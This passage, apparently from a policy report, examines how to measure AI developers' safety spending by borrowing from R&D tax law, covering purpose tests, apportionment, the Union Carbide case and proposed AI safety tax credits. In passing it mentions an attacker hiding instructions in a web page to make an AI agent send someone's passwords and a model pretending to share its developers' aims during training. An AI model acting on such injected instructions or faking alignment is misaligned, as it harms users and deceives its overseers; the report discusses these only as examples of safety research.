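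The ruling establishes that complying with a legal order need not be the main purpose of the work the order requires. If a law obliged an AI developer to continue a safety experiment it had already planned, the developer could still describe the work as research. The department's argument was nonetheless reasonable, because Moreton had to clean up the site whether or not anyone wanted the data, and a company that must do something by law hardly needs another motive.

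The department has since read the decision narrowly. It says activities after a failed experiment may qualify if they were an inherent part of the experiment from the start and the company had no parallel commercial activities. Moreton's plant never operated commercially. Most leading AI developers sell access to their models while they study them, so they would find it much harder to show that a piece of work had no other purpose.

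### A basketball shoe and an electric tricycle

Active Sports Management developed a signature shoe for the Australian basketball player Matthew Dellavedova. It registered its work making and testing successive prototypes as core R&D. In a 2023 decision, the tribunal found that the company's purpose was to develop a product it could market under Dellavedova's name and to find out which known design features suited him. *Active Sports Management Pty Ltd v Industry Innovation and Science Australia* (2024), a Federal Court of Australia judgment, reproduces the decision.

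The tribunal based this conclusion on what the company had done. The company's director described one video as a test of a prototype during training, but the tribunal thought it was plainly filmed for promotion. The manufacturer's Australian Twitter account had used the video to advertise the shoe, and nobody had used it to evaluate the prototype. The claim also failed for lack of a scientific method. The Federal Court dismissed the company's appeal in November 2024.

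The shoe and gas plant projects are more alike than the results suggest, because both companies applied known techniques to one particular case. They differed largely in their evidence. Moreton had written down what it wanted to learn before it lit the coal, while the tribunal found no record from the time showing that Active Sports had formulated its hypotheses before making or testing the prototypes.

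Some people had worried about this kind of result when the law was still a bill. A report by the Parliament of Australia included the objection that the bill's stated aim omitted half of the Frascati approach, the use of knowledge "to devise new applications", which is most of what companies do. The law as passed does include new products as a form of new knowledge, so a company may aim both to learn something and to sell the result. An AI developer should not lose credit for a safety technique just because it also makes the model easier to sell.

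The case of T.D.S. Biz, which was developing an electric tricycle, is less reassuring. The company had claimed about A$1.6 million for components from China. On 10 July 2019 the tax office disallowed the claim in an amended assessment. The next day the company applied to reclassify the cost of building its prototype from core to supporting R&D. The registration agency approved the change, which by law applied retroactively, and the tax office accepted it. The company still lost, because it lacked the separate approval it needed for overseas work. It had to forgo about A$702,000 and pay a penalty of half that sum.

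### What proves purpose

A plan is good evidence if the company wrote it before having a reason to tailor it to a claim. Moreton's 2008 document was persuasive partly because nobody writing it could have known the plant would fail. A plan for an AI project should state what the team wants to find out and how the answer would change the team's next steps. "Improve safety" would not be enough, because almost any project could include that phrase.

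Budget approvals can be better evidence than plans, because managers have to justify using one team's chips for another team's idea. If the request for a training run includes a revenue forecast and one line about safety, the main purpose is fairly clear. The OECD already expects a company to identify the purpose and source of funds for each R&D project, so checking approvals need not add much paperwork. The person who ordered the work may also know its purpose, but their job does not establish it, since a head of safety can commission a product feature and a sales director can ask for research into a dangerous fault. Moreton showed that even a government's order does not settle the main purpose of the work.

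An assessor could also ask what would have stopped the work. If a company would cancel a project for failing to make the model safer, but not for failing to bring in customers, the main purpose is probably safety. If the reverse is true, the main purpose is probably commercial. Managers rarely write such conditions down, but their decisions can reveal them. For example, if a company twice delayed a release because of poor coding scores, and never because of poor safety scores, that is some evidence of a commercial purpose.

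### Applying the test to preference training

In preference training, people or another AI model compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. The model can learn to refuse to help build a bomb, and it can also learn to write clearer emails. OpenAI worked on an early version with DeepMind's safety team in 2017, and developers later made the method a standard part of building chatbots. Under the 2002 spin-off principle, the early research could count as safety work, but each later use of the method would need its own assessment.

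For a typical commercial chatbot, the evidence would probably suggest that the training's main purpose is capability. The product team needs the training because the model is awkward to use without it, and the company probably wouldn't cancel it if the safety benefits turned out to be small. A training run could count as safety work if a safety team designed it to reduce deception and the company would abandon it if deception did not fall.

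The result also depends on how much work the assessor treats as one project. Suppose preference training uses 100 units of computing, 15 for comparisons about dangerous requests and 85 for making answers more useful. If the whole stage is one project with a commercial main purpose, none of the computing counts as safety work. If the company trains on the dangerous requests in a separate run, 15 units count, although the model may learn much the same things. A similar dispute arose in Moreton, where the company wanted the court to judge related activities in combination and the agency thought this would be appropriate only in some circumstances. A safety standard would need to fix the boundaries of a project before the company knew which boundaries gave it the more favorable result.

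A main-purpose test also produces large jumps in the amount counted. If the assessor judged purpose by computing alone, and safety's share of those 100 units rose from 45 to 55, the amount counted as safety work would go from zero to 100. Under the Australian definition, the dominant purpose is the most influential one, which need not use most of the resources. A company might carry out the whole stage mainly because it was afraid to release the model without safeguards, even if most of the comparisons were about emails. That is a sensible reading of "dominant", but it makes the outcome depend even more on the company's account of its reasons.

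Some comparisons may have no separate safety purpose. A model that does what its user meant is both more useful and easier to control. A developer that rewards this behaviour wants both results from the same example, and may never have considered which it wants more.

### Purpose claimed after the fact

The obvious objection to a main-purpose test is that a company can decide what its purpose was after learning which answer pays. T.D.S. Biz changed its classification the day after the tax office acted, without anyone having to show that its aims had been different all along. Advisers also tell claimants what to prepare. PwC's *Further guidance on assessing activity eligibility for the R&D Tax Incentive* recommends records that show an activity's different purposes and, in particular, that the main one was to support core R&D. The advice is sound, but a dishonest company could use it just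 as well to support a false claim.

Defenders of the test can reply that tribunals do not have to accept a company's own account of its purpose. Active Sports said it was generating new knowledge, and the tribunal decided otherwise after looking at how the company had made, tested and advertised its shoe. Courts and tribunals infer intentions from conduct in many areas of law, and there is no reason to think research is an exception.

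The reply is convincing when someone has the power to demand the evidence. Active Sports had to answer questions for most of a day, and an expert on athletic shoes explained why its video could not have served as a test. A reader of an AI developer's website has no such power, and the developer is least likely to publish the evidence that would best reveal a training run's purpose, such as budget requests and release decisions. A main-purpose test for safety spending would therefore need an outside assessor who could read those documents and interview the people who approved the work.

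## Counting only part of a mixed project

A main-purpose test counts a mixed project in full or not at all. An assessor who thinks both results are wrong can divide the cost instead. In the preference-training example, the 15 units for dangerous requests would then count whether the company trained on those requests separately or mixed them with everything else, so the company would gain nothing by redrawing the project's boundaries.

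The hard part is choosing the fraction. Statisticians and tax authorities use several methods, which can give very different answers for the same project.

### The additional cost of an experiment

A government may build the first of a new line of icebreakers almost entirely from existing materials and technology, and use it to break ice while engineers study how it performs. As with the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, the OECD counts only the additional cost due to the ship's experimental nature:

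*Amount counted = cost with the experiment − cost without it*

If the ship costs $130 million and an ordinary icebreaker for the same job would cost $110 million, then $20 million is R&D.

The $20 million has a clear meaning, because it is what the government gave up to learn something. But calculating it requires estimating the price of a ship that nobody built. That estimate should be fairly good here, since ordinary icebreakers have known prices. A project with no ordinary equivalent is harder to estimate. The OECD acknowledges that the organisations behind large defence and aerospace projects often cannot separate R&D from their other spending.

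### Software that research shares with the rest of the business

In its draft guidance on software, the OECD gives statisticians three steps for software that a company uses in a research project. They first ask whether the project as a whole meets the five Frascati criteria. The software does not have to meet them itself, so a routine program that records readings from laboratory equipment can count. They then ask whether the project would be viable without the software. Finally, they ask whether the company uses the software only for that project. If it has other uses, the company should divide the cost:

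*Amount counted = cost of the software × share that serves the research*

The formula applies only if the project passes the first two steps. For example, if an AI developer spends $2 million on a program for monitoring its agents, and a qualifying study accounts for 30% of the program's use, $600,000 counts.

The third step prevents a company from counting everything its research depends on. An AI safety team may need the company's main training software, data store and office network, but the rest of the company needs them too. The OECD is especially wary of software that earns revenue on its own, and presumes that a company should not count that software's full cost.

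Apportionment can give a different result from the additional-cost method. If the developer would have bought the monitoring program anyway to protect its product, the study's additional cost is zero, even though the study still accounts for 30% of the program's use. Apportionment divides a shared cost among everyone who benefits, while the additional-cost method assigns it to whoever would have paid regardless. Both methods are valid, but apportionment is better for measuring the resources safety researchers used, and the additional-cost method is better for measuring how much the company sacrificed for safety.

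### What the US research credit covers

The US research tax credit combines apportionment with fixed thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) estimates that the credit is worth an average of about 8.2% of additional research spending. The detailed rules on eligible work, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, amount to four tests.

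The spending must be of a kind that tax law treats as a research expense. The research must aim to discover technological information that would remove uncertainty about whether or how the company can make something, or how to design it. The company must intend to use this information in a new or improved "business component", meaning a product, process, software, technique, formula or invention that it sells or uses in its business. Finally, substantially all of the research activities must be part of a process of experimentation, in which the company identifies the uncertainty and evaluates one or more ways of resolving it. The improvement must concern function, performance, reliability or quality, not appearance.

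These tests are easier to pass than the Frascati criteria, because the company doesn't have to learn anything beyond the common knowledge of skilled professionals. In one of the regulation's examples, a food manufacturer needs a thinner blade to shred its product finely, but the material in its existing blade breaks when machined that thin. The manufacturer's work qualifies because it tries different designs and materials until one works. A retailer that compares several vendors' warehouse programs and buys the best one has not done research. By analogy, an AI developer that tested several new designs for a safety classifier could pass, but one that chose a classifier from a catalogue could not.

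Once the work qualifies, only certain costs count. They are wages, supplies, some rented computing and, in most cases, 65% of payments to outside researchers. The IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a 1989 regulation from the US tax authority, divides wages by time unless the company can show that another method is more appropriate:

*Wages counted = total wages × hours of qualifying work ÷ all hours worked*

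A researcher who earns $300,000 and spends 60% of the year on qualifying work adds $180,000 to the company's qualifying costs. Once the share reaches 80%, the company may count the whole salary. It may also count the time of a manager who directly supervises the experiments and a secretary who types up laboratory results, but not the time of the manager's boss or a payroll clerk who pays the scientists.

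The regulation generally lets a company count only additional electricity costs. Laboratory lighting generally doesn't qualify, but the company can count the extra power for a laser experiment if it shows that the special character of the research required an extraordinary expense.

The rules on computing fit AI developers poorly. A company cannot count chips it owns as supplies, because the law excludes property that loses value over several years. It can count rented computers only if someone else owns and operates them, they are off its premises, and it is not their primary user. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* points out that the Treasury wrote these conditions in 1989 with shared mainframes in mind and has not revised them since. Nobody has defined "primary user" for this purpose. If it means whoever uses a machine more than half the time, a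 cloud customer may be unable to tell whether its rental costs count, and a developer that rents a whole data centre almost certainly cannot count them. A safety standard could borrow the US method for salaries, but it would need its own rule for computing, which is often the larger cost.

### The 80% rule and the shrink-back rule

"Substantially all" in the fourth test means at least 80%. The company can measure the fraction by cost or on another reasonable basis that it applies consistently:

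*If experimentation ÷ all research activities ≥ 80%, the whole project qualifies*

In another of the regulation's examples, a carmaker lowers a car's hood to save fuel and finds that this disturbs the cooling system. Designing and testing alternatives makes up 85% of the work of updating the model. The other 15% involves no experimentation, but it also qualifies if it passes the first test and is not on the list of excluded activities.

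If a project fails the tests, the shrink-back rule lets the company apply them again to the most significant part of the product, then to smaller parts, until one passes or there is nothing left to divide. For example, installing a standard business management system is not research, but the work of keeping its data synchronised with an old program's can qualify if the company has to invent a way to do it and tests several new algorithms.

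Suppose a project costs $10 million, of which $7 million is experimentation. At 70%, the whole project fails the test. If one component cost $6 million, including $5.4 million of experimentation, it passes at 90% and the company can count all $6 million. That is reasonably close to the $7 million actually spent on experimentation, but only because the company tracked the component's costs separately.

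Little Sandy Coal, which owned a shipyard in Indiana, lost its claim because it lacked such records. It had claimed the credit for designing and building new vessels, including a tanker and a dry dock, in the year to June 2014. It argued that the vessels were pilot models, and its case relied heavily on how much of each vessel was new. The Tax Court rejected the claim in 2021, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in *Little Sandy Coal Company v. Commissioner* (2023).

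The courts held that the 80% fraction measures the work people did, so a company can't meet it just by showing that a ship was new. If engineers spend 10,000 hours designing and testing a completely new ship, and welders then spend 90,000 hours building it to settled plans, only 10% of the work is experimentation. Construction can be part of an experiment if the builder uses it to evaluate the design. But the shipyard had no adequate records of how much time its workers spent on that, and the appeals court would not accept rough estimates instead.

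AI developers could easily make the same mistake. A company might build a new safety method into every stage of a model's training and report the whole training cost as safety spending. Even if the method is new and important, developing it may have been only a small part of the work.

### A fixed 25% for software with two kinds of user

The US rules also include a safe harbour for software that serves both a company's own administration and outsiders such as customers. A safe harbour is a simple fixed rule that the authority accepts in place of a detailed calculation. Software for internal administration qualifies for the credit only if it passes a stricter test of innovation, which does not apply to software for outsiders. The Treasury Department and the IRS's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2016) explains that many modern systems serve both purposes.

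The Code of Federal Regulations presumes that dual-function software is mainly internal. The company can still count any part that serves only outsiders. For the shared remainder, it can count 25% of the research cost if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of use:

*Amount counted = cost of the outsider-only part + 25% × cost of the shared part*

In the regulation's example, a company spends $50,000 on software, half of it on a part that only outsiders use. It expects outsiders to account for 15% of the other half's processing time, so it can count all of the first $25,000 and a quarter of the second, for a total of $31,250. If it could not separate out any part but expected 15% outside use of the whole, it could count a quarter of the $50,000, or $12,500. With 5% outside use, it could count nothing unless the software passed the stricter test.

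The company has to make its estimate when development begins, using an objective method that is reasonable in its industry. The regulation's suggested measures are processing time, the amount of data transferred, or the number of screens in the user interface. These could give quite different estimates if, for example, a program has twenty screens for staff and two for customers, but the customers' screens generate most of the traffic.

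A similar rule could apply to an AI developer's conversation-logging system, which might help both to bill customers and to detect misuse. The developer would count the misuse detector in full and a fixed percentage of the shared database. This rule would be easy to administer, but it would reward a company for adding a small safety function to an expensive system. On a $40 million database, raising the expected safety use from 9% to 10% would add $10 million to the company's counted safety spending.

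### Union Carbide's experiments on the production line

The main US dispute about additional cost involved three experiments that the chemical company Union Carbide ran at two plants in Louisiana in 1994 and 1995. The plants kept making products for sale during the experiments.

In the first experiment, engineers tried to reduce coke, a harmful deposit inside the furnaces that turn petroleum into ethylene. They twice treated the furnace coils with a compound from Amoco before making a normal amount of ethylene. The compound did not work. In the second, they tried a catalyst called UCAT-J nineteen times in place of the usual one for making polyethylene, but gave up because it caused operating problems and too much substandard plastic. In the third, they spent two weeks testing whether sodium borohydride would remove an unwanted by-product from butadiene, and concluded that it did.

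According to the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal (2012), the company claimed nearly $18 million of research credits for the two years in its original tax returns and later asked for over $8 million more for 106 further projects. The later claim covered more than $200 million of spending, and the Tax Court examined about $55 million of it. The court found that only $1,045 qualified, according to Mondaq's account of the 2009 ruling, *US Tax Court provides further guidance on research credit claims*.

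The court accepted that the first two experiments were research. It did not accept the third, the sodium borohydride test, because the company had not analysed or compared the results afterwards, even though this was the only experiment that worked. An AI developer that adds a new safeguard to a training run and merely notes that the model seems better might fail to qualify for the same reason.

The larger dispute was about raw materials. Union Carbide wanted to count all the supplies that went into the products, including those it would have bought without any experiment. When a judge at the appeal asked whether the company should get the credit for everything, even though it would have made and sold the product anyway, its lawyer replied, "Absolutely your honor."

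The company had a reasonable argument. The law covers supplies "used in the conduct of qualified research", and the company could not have tested a catalyst for making polyethylene without making polyethylene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce stressed in *Union Carbide Co. v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that the company had to run its plants for extended periods to test the improvements. The Tax Court agreed that the experiments could not have happened without the raw materials, but held that the company used them in the production process it was studying, not in the study itself. US law treats a product and the process for making it as separate business components, and the research concerned only the process.

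The appeals court upheld the decision. Korman (2012) explained for the court in *Union Carbide v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* that the credit is meant to help with research costs that a company would not otherwise bear. Paying for supplies that it would have bought regardless "simply creates an unintended windfall". The judges accepted the tax authority's view that such supplies are indirect research costs, which its regulations exclude from the credit.

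International Tax Review's *Manufacturers hit by US ruling in Union Carbide R&D case* quotes an adviser who thought the company had tried to claim too much and should have made a good-faith effort to separate research supplies from production supplies. That looks feasible for the catalyst experiment, because runs with UCAT-J needed about the same amounts of ethylene, hexene and butene as runs with the usual catalyst, so the ordinary runs provided a baseline. The cost of the extra substandard plastic would arguably have been an additional cost of the research.

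The legal basis for the ruling is weaker than its economic logic. One of the three judges, Rosemary Pooler, agreed with the result but thought Congress "may well have intended" to cover supplies that a company would have bought anyway. In April 2026, two industry groups asked the Tax Court to abandon the rule in a dispute involving another company, J.G. Boswell. Their *Brief of the National Association of Manufacturers and the American Chemistry Council* (2026) argues that the law covers any amount spent on supplies used in research, with no exception for production materials. It also points out that the Supreme Court has since overruled or limited the precedents that led the appeals judges to defer to the tax authority.

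The groups' members would gain from a broader credit, but their argument about the wording is serious. The argument does not show that counting ordinary production materials is a good way to measure research. A safety standard could avoid the legal problem by stating explicitly that only additional costs count.

### Canada's two kinds of production run

The Canada Revenue Agency's *SR&ED during Production Runs Policy* sets separate rules for experiments on production lines. SR&ED, short for Scientific Research and Experimental Development, is Canada's research tax credit. Canadian law excludes commercial production from the credit, but a company may need to run its factory to find out whether a new process works.

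If the company carries out the run for the sake of the experiment, the agency calls it experimental production, and the cost of the whole run can qualify. If the company would have made the goods anyway and does an experiment at the same time, only the experimental work qualifies:

*Experimental run: amount counted = cost of the whole run*

*Commercial run with an experiment: amount counted = additional cost of the experiment*

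If ordinary production costs $500,000 and the experiment adds $40,000 for a new additive and extra tests, the company can count $540,000 in the first case and $40,000 in the second. Union Carbide's experiments look like the second case.

The Canadian approach uses a main-purpose test to choose the method, so it has the same weakness. A company can add $500,000 to its eligible spending by persuading the agency that it ran the factory to learn something. Canada partly offsets this by taking back some of the credit when a company sells what it made from materials it had claimed. At a credit rate of 15%, materials costing $500,000 would earn a $75,000 credit, and if the company sold the output for $300,000, it would have to repay $45,000. The OECD makes no such deduction for pilot plants, because statisticians want to know how much research took place, regardless of who paid for it.

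AI developers would need something like the Canadian repayment rule. A company could train a large model, report it as a safety experiment, and put it on sale six months later. The company might have described the model honestly at first and then changed its plans. But once the model goes on sale, the company should revise its earlier figure to count only the additional cost of the safety work.

### A safety experiment inside a training run

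Suppose an AI developer plans to train a model for sale, using 1,000,000 chip-hours. Its safety team wants to know whether removing texts about dangerous viruses from the training data would make the model less useful to someone trying to build a weapon. The team uses 20,000 chip-hours to filter the data and 15,000 to test the model at intervals during training. The rest of the run goes ahead as planned.

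The experiment added 35,000 chip-hours, plus the salaries of the people who designed the filter and studied the results. A company that followed Union Carbide's reasoning would report 1,035,000 chip-hours, almost thirty times as much. It could truthfully say that the experiment required the training run, but it would have done the run anyway.

If the filter also removes useful biology texts, and the company trains the model for 30,000 more chip-hours to make up for it, those hours also count toward safety, and the total rises to 65,000. If the smaller data set instead lets the run finish 50,000 chip-hours early, the total falls to −15,000, although the team did the same work. A sensible standard would count the filtering and testing in full and report any chip-hours saved separately.

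The baseline would be harder to establish for an AI developer than for a chemical plant. Union Carbide could compare its experiments with ordinary runs on the same equipment, but a developer trains few leading models and changes many things each time. The best evidence would be the budget that managers approved before the safety team proposed its experiment. A company could abuse this by first approving an unrealistically small training run and then counting the rest as safety work, so an auditor would need to check whether the original plan would have produced a model worth selling.

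Additional costs also do not always add up to the total. Suppose a run uses 100 units of computing, and either its commercial value or its value to safety research would have been enough for managers to approve it. Removing either purpose would save no computing, so each has an additional cost of zero and all 100 units go uncounted. If managers would have approved the run only for both purposes, each has an additional cost of 100, and the two add up to 200. A developer that wants to publish a full breakdown of its computing would need a separate category for shared costs or an agreed way to divide them.

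The method can also make efficient safety research look small. The team in the example needed only 35,000 chip-hours to study its filter because it used a run the company was doing anyway. If it had trained a separate model for the study, using 200,000 chip-hours, all of them would have counted. A company that cared mainly about its published figure would choose the separate model, even if the result was less informative. This is a good reason not to treat a spending share as a measure of how much safety research a company achieves.

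Apportionment would be hard to apply to the same run because it needs a way to divide the shared computing. The company could count 2% of the run if 2% of the training texts went through a special safety procedure, or 40% if 40% of its tests concerned safety. The additional-cost method is better here because the company had already decided to train the model, and nobody has to guess how much of each chip-hour belonged to safety.

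Apportionment is more useful when one training stage contains separate material for each purpose, as in the preference-training example, where the logs could be used to justify a 15% share. When the same examples serve both purposes, there is nothing separate to count. The additional cost of safety would often be zero, because the company would have used those examples anyway. Zero is a fair answer for a reader who wants to know what the company did beyond its commercial interest, though it may seem harsh.

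### Accuracy, cost and sudden jumps

With thresholds, companies don't have to calculate exact fractions, but the errors can be large. The following table applies three rules to a hypothetical project of 100 units, assuming that an assessor can measure the true safety share and that no smaller component would qualify. The last two columns use the US thresholds for experimentation and outside use, adapted to safety.

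| True safety share | Exact apportionment | 80% rule | 25% safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 79% | 79 | 0 | 25 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 | 25 |

At or above the threshold, the 80% rule is wrong by at most 20 units, but just below it the error is 79. The safe harbour overstates the amount for any share from 10% up to 25%, and understates it for larger shares. These errors hardly matter for a single small project. They might also cancel out over hundreds of projects if companies did not know where the thresholds were.

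Companies know about the 80% rule and can arrange their projects to meet it. Suppose a project has 70 units of safety experiments and 30 of routine work. At 70%, it fails the rule. If the company moves 13 units of routine work to another project, the safety share rises to 70/87, or just over 80%, and all 87 units count. The shrink-back rule deliberately allows something similar, because it would be unfair to refuse real research for being part of a larger job. But this means the company's accountants can influence the total without any change in the research.

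Exact apportionment avoids these jumps but takes more work to administer. Researchers have to record their time, and someone has to decide how to classify a meeting about both safety and sales. Chip use is easier to apportion because usage logs already exist. A developer could label each job as safety, capability or mixed when it starts, and apportion only the mixed ones.

A less generous safe harbour could still be useful. A developer might count 5% of any mixed run in which it reasonably expected at least 10% of the work to concern safety, and could count more only if it had records to support the larger figure. This would understate the safety work of developers with poor records, giving them a reason to keep better ones, and no developer could raise its safety share by relying on the safe harbour. The largest training runs should have no safe harbour, because one percentage point of a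 $1 billion run is worth $10 million, which would pay for a great deal of careful bookkeeping.

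## Listing safety subjects and having an outside body certify them

Apportionment helps only after somebody has decided which part of the work concerns safety. A legislature can settle much of that in advance by listing the subjects that qualify and letting experts rule on doubtful projects.

A list of safety subjects can separate safety research from capability research, which the Frascati criteria cannot do. Nobody has to investigate motives, because a company that studies interpretability to impress customers still produces interpretability research. Most cases should be easy to decide, companies know what will count before they spend the money, and experts can add subjects as the field changes. Two US proposals for a safety tax credit take this approach.

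### A 25% credit for eight subjects

ARI's 2025 memo proposes a 25% credit on research in eight areas: governance, security, safety, bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. The memo defines each area in one line. "AI safety", for example, means investigating robustness and fail-safe mechanisms.

A developer would have to spend more on these subjects than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions where security required them, and maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, a document setting out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The Treasury and the IRS would run the credit, which would expire after ten years. They could consult other agencies on definitions, including the standards institute NIST and the Federal Trade Commission, but wouldn't have to.

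Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, written for ARI, illustrates the scheme with a fictional developer that earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel calls a quarter of that spending, $10 million, the "tax-exempt portion" of the company's income. A tax credit normally reduces the tax bill directly, so a $10 million credit would save the company $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21% US corporate tax would save only $2.1 million. The reward for relabelling a project as qualifying research would therefore be almost five times as large if the $10 million is a credit.

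The growth requirement has a similar problem. Haykel says it ensures that the credit pays for new research instead of subsidising existing research, but the example applies the 25% to all qualifying spending. If the company had spent $40 million the year before, spending $39 million this year would earn nothing, while spending $41 million would earn $10.25 million. A finance director at $39 million would have a strong reason to reclassify $2 million of product spending as alignment research. If the credit were 25% of the increase alone, reaching $41 million would earn only $250,000.

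Even then, a company could show growth every year by interpreting the eight subjects a little more broadly. Congress could prevent this by making the company recalculate the previous year's figure under the new interpretation. The ordinary US research credit has a similar consistency rule.

Haykel expects publication to help outsiders judge whether the credit is promoting meaningful research. It probably would, since a paper with nothing about safety would be embarrassing to defend. But readers usually can't tell whether a ten-page paper came from $50,000 of work or $50 million.

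### Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's credit

Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, law professors at the University of Alabama, propose a more ambitious plan in *Racing to Safety*, which they circulated in 2025 as *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* and published in the *SMU Law Review* in 2026. They argue that AI companies spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on making systems powerful than on making them safe, because the companies keep the profits while the public bears the worst risks. A tax credit could make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, and they think this is easier to defend in Washington than a restriction on US companies.

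The draft abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) combines the research credit with a credit for customers who buy safe AI, escalating tax penalties for developers that break the rules, and public research funded by those penalties. The published abstract no longer lists penalties as a separate mechanism and instead proposes funding public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers.

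The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft for the same blog, writes that the credit would cover "verifiable safety expenditures", such as alignment research, testing against malicious attacks, interpretability, and training staff in secure AI design. Staff training isn't research, so the credit would be broader than its name suggests. According to the draft, nobody has a precise measure of safety investment. The plan is to start with broad categories that an official can verify and refine them as the field matures, because waiting for a perfect measure would favour capability work.

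Listing safety subjects and having an outside body certify them is a reasonable way to begin, but safety work remains hard to separate from capability work. Arbel (2025), *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, a summary on Arbel's website, describes tax rules that would favour testing and alignment over "pure capability enhancements". Pure capability work is easy to classify, but the phrase does not settle how to treat a training run that serves both aims. The IRS would rely on detailed documentation from companies, emerging industry benchmarks, and its own experience with research claims.

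Benchmarks are a risky basis for certifying safety work. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that companies can portray capability advances as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with general ability. An official who accepted such a score as proof of safety work would be paying companies to build more capable models.

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, calls the difficulty of telling safety spending from capability spending the most serious objection to the subsidy. He and Eyal-Cohen propose attestation and audits to address it. He also argues that companies already have all the incentive they need to invest in capability, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy into capability research would be "economically irrational", especially given the risk to their reputations.

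This doesn't address the worry most tax officials would have, which is that a company will relabel its spending without diverting any of it. If a company spends $1 billion on training it would have done anyway and describes $200 million of that as alignment, a 25% credit pays it $50 million for the new description. Doing so would be dishonest but rational, and it would damage the company's reputation only if somebody found out.

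Arbel is more convincing about what an honest company would do. He accepts that the leading developers have plenty of money, but expects the credit to influence which team a research director gives the next group of engineers or cluster of GPUs. A 25% discount could well change that decision.

In Narotzki's account, a company would lose tax benefits it had already received if its systems later caused significant safety failures, which would give developers another reason to be careful. But this would not catch a false claim by a company that avoided an accident by luck, and it could punish an honest company whose safety research didn't work.

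Neither proposal appears to have made it into a bill. In March 2025 Axios reported that ARI was about to press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget reconciliation package, which Congress passed in July without it. In April 2026 Arbel still called the professors' credit a proposal. A bipartisan bill that FedScoop covered in early 2026 would create a different AI tax credit, paying companies 30% of the cost of training employees to use, manage and build AI systems, up to $2,500 per employee.

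### A list made for counting papers

The list from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) is a useful comparison because ETO has no money to hand out. ETO tracks trends in AI research and needed to decide which papers concern safety. It found no accepted definition, so it wrote one with analysts from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

ETO counts research as AI safety work if it aims to make AI systems do their jobs in real-world use "with minimal adverse side effects". CSET staff applied this definition to a set of articles, marked each as safety research or not, and revised the definition's wording over several rounds. ETO then wrote simple automatic rules, many based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label a much larger set of papers, trained a classifier on them, and ran the classifier on all the English-language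 AI articles in its database.

The guidance behind the definition is more careful than either tax proposal. Safety must be a paper's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article is not enough. The connection must also be direct. A better general training method probably doesn't count, even though it may make a system more reliable. ETO treats heavy emphasis on benchmark gains as a sign that a paper is not about safety, and it excludes papers whose subject or argument is unclear.

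The three lists share the field's core subjects but differ on peripheral ones. The middle column gives the examples in Narotzki's review, which may not be exhaustive.

| Subject | ARI | Eyal-Cohen and Arbel | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resistance to attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting private data | Yes | Not among the examples | Mostly no |
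| Interaction between people and AI | Yes | Not among the examples | Yes |
| Governance | Yes | Not among the examples | Some, but less often for public policy |
| Training staff in secure design | Not listed | Yes | Only research about such training |

A developer that spent $60 million on the first three subjects and $40 million on privacy would report $100 million under ARI's list and perhaps $60 million under ETO's. Privacy research also shows that a subject's name can be a poor guide to the work's purpose. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use privacy technologies, bias measures, evaluations and alignment techniques partly to influence how the law treats them.

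ETO warns that its numbers are estimates and that informed people could draw the boundary elsewhere. That is fine for a chart of research trends. But ETO classifies finished papers, and most of the scholars who wrote them had no reason to make their work look like safety research. A tax credit would soon give them a reason, and anyone can add the word "alignment" to an abstract.

### Product work under a safety heading

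Three of ARI's subjects show how far a one-line definition can stretch.

ARI describes alignment as approaches to ensuring that AI systems "align with human values". A study of whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims during training clearly fits this description. Teaching a shopping assistant to recommend products its users like arguably fits too, since people value good recommendations.

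Whether robustness research counts as safety work should depend on what might go wrong. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page to make an AI agent send him someone's passwords, and research on resisting this trick is safety work by almost any standard. A voice assistant may also misunderstand its owner because the kitchen is noisy. ETO's list explicitly includes problems with noise in input data, so a project to fix the assistant could qualify if robustness was its main subject, even though the worst likely result of the fault is a mistaken food order.

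Human-AI collaboration is the loosest of the three. ARI defines it as research on "effective human-AI interaction paradigms". This could cover an experiment on whether human supervisors notice when an agent starts doing something dangerous, but also a trial of which of two coding assistant layouts persuades more programmers to accept its suggestions. The winning layout might make the product less safe if programmers accept more code without reading it.

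The wording matters within a single organisation too. The memo describes fairness research as finding and reducing discriminatory outcomes, while Haykel's version describes it as ensuring that all users benefit comparably. Improving a chatbot's Swahili would easily fit the second description, even though a company planning to sell the chatbot in Kenya would do it anyway.

A certifier could narrow these subjects by asking what the project changes. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests judging safety research by whether it improves safety relative to capability. By that standard, a defence against hidden instructions would pass if it stopped more attacks without making the agent more capable in general. *Safetywashing* asks people who design new safety tests to report how closely scores correlate with general capability.

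The relative test works best for projects with a measurable result. It is harder to apply to much interpretability research, which is meant to explain a model and changes neither its safety nor its capability. The test could also reject useful work, such as a method that makes a model much safer and slightly better at coding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts other desirable goals that research might serve as a reason to fund it. A certifier should probably ask companies to name a specific danger and show how the project would reduce it, and use the capability comparison to decide which claims need a closer look.

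### Official designation for orphan drugs

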